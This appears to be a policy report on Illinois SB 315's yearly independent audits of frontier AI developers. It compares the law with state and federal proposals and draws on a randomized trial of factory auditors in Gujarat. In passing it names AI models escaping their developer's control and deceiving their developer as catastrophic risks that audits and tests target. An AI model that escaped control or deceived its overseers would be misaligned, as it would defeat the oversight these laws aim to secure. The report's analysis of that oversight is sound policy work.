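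## Illinois: the first required yearly audit of frontier AI developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it requires the largest frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. The developers choose and pay these auditors, whereas the EU's AI Office can test a frontier model with its own staff. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Illinois is the third state to regulate these companies, after California and New York, and the only one of the three to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

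### Which companies need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, need an audit. A start-up that spent $3 billion on training but had revenue of only $400 million would have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but it would not need an auditor.

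The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of their developer or user.

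From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, large developers must register with the state, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and avoid misleading statements about such risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must start hiring auditors on the same date, and a company that becomes large later has 90 days to find one. An auditor who starts work in January 2028 can examine a year of reports and statements, but will have almost no record of whether the company follows the framework that Illinois requires. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first informative findings about frameworks may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

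### What the auditor sees and reports

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The state does not license auditors or approve a developer's choice of auditor.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has no detailed equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which also calls for outside audits that rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until detailed standards are written, each auditor in Illinois will have considerable freedom to decide how thorough to be.

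Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Illinois does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest. Illinois also does not limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer. The Digital Services Act has stricter rules for auditors of large platforms.

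Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything they have published under the Act. They can require the auditor to read documents on their premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or use of the models. An auditor should have both written into the contract, since METR discovered Anthropic's mistaken answer about training only by asking for details that were not in the company's report.

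The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main safety section, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. The auditor must list the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and information they used. The lead auditor signs the report, so at least one named person is accountable for it.

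Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. So the officials receive much the same document as the public. The Act's confidentiality rules account for the possibility that officials hold an unredacted copy, but the audit provisions do not entitle them to one. The EU's AI Office has better access, because companies that follow the Code of Practice can redact their Model Reports only where national security law requires it.

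### Compliance and safety

The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to let a named executive decide whether the score is acceptable. The auditor can confirm that staff asked the questions and that the executive made the decision. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 200 questions would reveal a dangerous ability, or whether the executive accepted too high a score.

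A company with a lax framework could therefore get a clean report, while one with a strict framework could get a critical report for missing a single promise. Gray found a similar fault in the audits of Facebook and Google, which started from management's own claims. Judging developers against their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The Act requires them to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, which discourages them from quietly weakening it, but sets no minimum level of safety for the framework.

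A writer from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI, makes the same distinction in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The article argues that developers need "an independent crash test of the products themselves" as well as an audit of their promises. Fathom helped develop the approach it recommends, but the article describes the gap accurately. The crash-test comparison fits the remedy less well because, unlike a crash test, a test of whether an AI model might deceive its developer has no agreed pass mark.

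Two parts of the Illinois audit bear on safety itself. In reviewing internal controls, an auditor could examine whether internal reviewers have enough time, see the full evidence and can reach the board, as ONR's inspectors do at British nuclear sites. The auditor must also check compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who thought that a company's evidence plainly contradicted its published conclusion would have grounds to report it. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would not cover an honest but weak safety case.

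The unmonitored AI agents that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 illustrate how the audit might work. If Anthropic had committed in its framework to monitoring all such agents, an Illinois auditor who found the lapse would have to report it if it was a material deviation. If Anthropic had committed to monitoring them only "where appropriate", the auditor might have found nothing to report.

### Recommendations that a developer can ignore

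When the auditor finds material deviations, the report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance. The Act does not require the developer to carry them out, reply to them or report later on what it has done. Illinois therefore has no equivalent of the remedial-action report that large platforms must publish in Europe. The next year's auditor could check whether the developer had fixed a fault, but the Act does not specifically require this.

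Ignoring a recommendation still carries some legal risk. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement, skips its audit or fails to publish a required document, and could use a public report of a deviation to decide what to investigate. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the state cannot block a model because of a bad audit. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Large developers will probably worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

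The Act also protects a developer's internal reviewers. A company may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting, with reasonable cause, a breach of the Act or a substantial danger to the public. They can report to the state, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Boeing engineer who questioned the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor had no comparable route to the company's directors.

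### California and New York

Illinois lawmakers built most of the Act from two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a core template. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Levi and colleagues list the main differences:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
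|---|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| How many casualties count as catastrophic? | More than 50 | A threshold of 100 | More than 50 |
| How soon must a developer report a serious incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Does it require a yearly independent audit? | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

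California and New York rely on the companies' own documents. A regulator or journalist can compare a framework with what the company later says it did, but will struggle to tell whether that account is accurate. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Other states may benefit too, because a developer will probably use much the same framework everywhere. If an Illinois auditor reports that a company broke its framework, California officials can read the report and ask whether the company also broke the framework it uses there.

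### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The main dispute is over whether developers should hire their own auditors. Illinois would let a developer replace an auditor that criticized it without giving a reason, much as European law let X replace its auditor, FTI Consulting.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies this objection to proposals for the state to license private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to judge developers. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that competing private assessors can update their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. The institute replies that assessors who compete for developers' business have a financial reason to be lenient. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed in 2026. Connecticut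 has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The institute would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money, so it would have a reason to inspect developers carefully and charge more for weak safeguards. In a separate article, the Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance to explain another advantage. A homeowner who installs fireproof materials also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that does not burn, so it has a stronger reason to pay for prevention.

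The Washington research organisation CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist, and so cannot set a sensible price. It adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS is mainly discussing businesses that use AI. An insurer could demand more information from a frontier developer, but it would then need much the same expertise as an auditor.

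Very large disasters are harder to insure. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer would have little financial reason to demand a $20 million safeguard, even if it removed most of the risk and was well worth the money to society. Insurance is therefore more promising for moderate harms than for the catastrophes the Illinois law addresses, unless the government requires developers to carry very high coverage.

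Government assessors would not depend on a developer for their next contract, and they could compare confidential evidence from several companies. But the EU's AI Office is already short of staff, and a single state would probably find it even harder to recruit. A government team can also come under political pressure to approve a national champion or to punish a company that has fallen out of favour.

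In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous private audits are a practical way for outsiders to gain justified trust in a developer's claims. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance for all frontier AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Illinois does not require auditors to state a level of assurance, although readers can infer something about it from the required description of methods. Brundage and colleagues accept that their plan needs many more auditors and credible oversight of them, and Illinois provides no such oversight.

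Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has since founded a nonprofit institute to promote these audits. He suggested in an interview with Fortune (2026) that large customers and insurers could also push AI companies to hire auditors. If they did, a developer would have some reason to prefer a strict auditor, because a lenient one's report would not reassure a careful customer. But that incentive protects the customer, and a bank buying an AI system may care much more about its own data than about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

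### A trial with factory auditors

Besides government inspectors and auditors whom a company picks, a third option is private auditors whom the company does not control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), describes a trial of this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat already required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the state's pollution control board. The researchers worked with the board and randomly put about half of 473 factories into a new system for two years. In that system, the board assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff visited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards to repeat the measurements, which is called a back-check.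 In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from picking better auditors.

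Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to fear punishment by the board, made the largest cuts.

This is unusually good evidence about audits, because the random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner factories chose more honest auditors. But the trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or the later bonuses. A reform that copied only one of these changes might achieve much less.

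### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Illinois could copy central payment fairly easily by having the state pay the auditors. It already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the Act. Legislators would have to amend the law to add auditors' fees to that charge.

Random assignment is harder with few companies and few qualified auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of factories that needed similar measurements. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, each will expect to audit the same developers again soon and may want to stay on good terms with them. The state would also have to exclude firms with conflicts of interest, which could leave a single candidate. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor for writing a critical report.

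Back-checks work best on facts that a second person can verify, such as whether a developer ran a promised test, whether monitoring was on during a given week, or whether an executive approved a release in advance. If a second team rechecks one finding in five at random, an auditor who has falsified ten findings has about an 11% chance of going undetected. The method is weaker for judgements, such as whether a framework is "adequate", because two honest auditors may disagree.

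The audits of online platforms suggest that AI auditors may also fail by avoiding the most difficult questions. The platforms' auditors often did so, even though they criticised the companies that paid them. Gujarat's reforms would make an auditor less afraid of losing a client, but they would not set a standard where none exists or require the auditor to look beyond a narrow contract.

Even honest reports would reduce the danger only if someone acted on them. The pollution board could punish the worst factories, but the Illinois attorney general can seek only modest penalties, and only for breaches of the Act. The Gujarat study therefore strongly supports changing how auditors are chosen and paid, but it is much weaker evidence that this would make AI developers safer.

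### The FRONTIER Act

Federal legislation could replace the Illinois audit before it has had much effect. The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

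The bill would require a yearly compliance audit, in wording very similar to the Illinois law's. It would expressly give auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents, but the auditors would check only whether the company had followed its own framework.

The largest developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. This requirement would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would examine internal use as well as public releases. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the regulator saw it.

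Adequacy depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would let an IVO judge safety directly, but the IVO would also have to estimate benefits such as future medical discoveries, which safety experts are not especially qualified to do. A developer could also defend an enormous risk by predicting even larger benefits.

The bill includes a remedial-action report with a tight timetable:

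| Days after the developer receives the assessment | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about each recommended correction |
| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Commerce Department a report that includes the IVO's opinion |

A developer that failed to file this report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, though the bill itself does not make failing to correct a problem a violation. The department could also order a new assessment to confirm earlier findings or check whether a company had made its corrections. If it ordered these assessments at random, they would be similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

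Developers would still choose and pay their IVOs, so the Institute for Law & AI's objection applies. To counter this, the bill would put an IVO's licence at risk if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That is a good reason to be strict, but a lenient IVO might not lose its licence until years after it had earned its fees. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would encourage firms to enter the market but remove another penalty for careless work.

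Developers would not need approval before releasing a model. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, internal use or release.

The secretary would have limited time to replace a provisional order with a final one. Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing on 11 March, the last permitted day. The secretary would have to decide the case by 10 April and issue a final order by 15 April, when the provisional order would lapse. If the department missed the 15 April deadline, the developer could resume, and the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of imminent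 risk. These limits protect companies from an indefinite ban without proof, but an understaffed department could lose its power to stop a dangerous model by working too slowly.

### Anthropic's proposals and Amodei's plan

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal law that would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would review the developer's risk reports and publish a verdict on the evidence and the level of risk. Evaluators could criticise the developer publicly as long as they protected confidential information. These evaluations would be much closer to METR's reviews than to an Illinois compliance audit.

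Anthropic acknowledged the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most generous assessor. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay them through a common fund. Both ideas resemble the Gujarat reforms. Anthropic also wanted the government to build its own capacity for evaluation, so that government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

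The framework offered several options for blocking a model. An agency might act if a developer had skipped an evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might impose a restriction itself or have to go to court. In an emergency it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

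Anthropic then gave some congressional offices a draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO concludes that the risk exists, which could be weeks earlier.

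The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have to prove this risk in court, and evaluators would not need a licence. If officials had not gathered enough evidence by the launch date, the model could go on sale.

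Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that legislators would naturally treat a circulated draft as what the company was asking for. The criticism is fair on the power to block, because Anthropic had listed a court requirement as one of several options in June and the draft made it the rule.

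Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give assessors a fixed period to work before the danger could compound. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months of part-time work, so 90 days is a realistic minimum for a team that starts with good access. If the wait ended automatically, a regulator that needed more time would have to use its power to block training.

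None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. They differ most in what a slow or undecided regulator could prevent:

| Proposal | Who assesses the developer? | Who can block a model? | What if the regulator runs out of time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | An independent evaluator, later perhaps a government one | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chose | An emergency restriction would end if no court upheld it in time |
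| FRONTIER Act (July) | A compliance auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the largest companies | The commerce secretary | The emergency order would lapse and the developer could resume |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Evaluators on a Commerce Department register | A court, at the government's request | The developer could release the model |
| Amodei's plan (November) | Outside testers, including some inside the company | The government | It would have perhaps 60 to 90 days to act before a much stronger model helped to build the next |

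### What federal law would do to the Illinois audit

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. That would probably end the Illinois audit. The federal compliance audit would replace part of it, starting up to a year after the law passed. The largest companies would also undergo the stricter IVO assessment. Illinois could no longer require more if the federal system proved weak.

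Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that Congress should do this only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the June framework. After the leak, Anthropic told Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The Illinois law lets the state's emergency management agency recognise federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, including on independent audits. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them would count as breaking the Illinois law. Companies would avoid a duplicate audit, and the state's attorney general could still act if federal officials did not.
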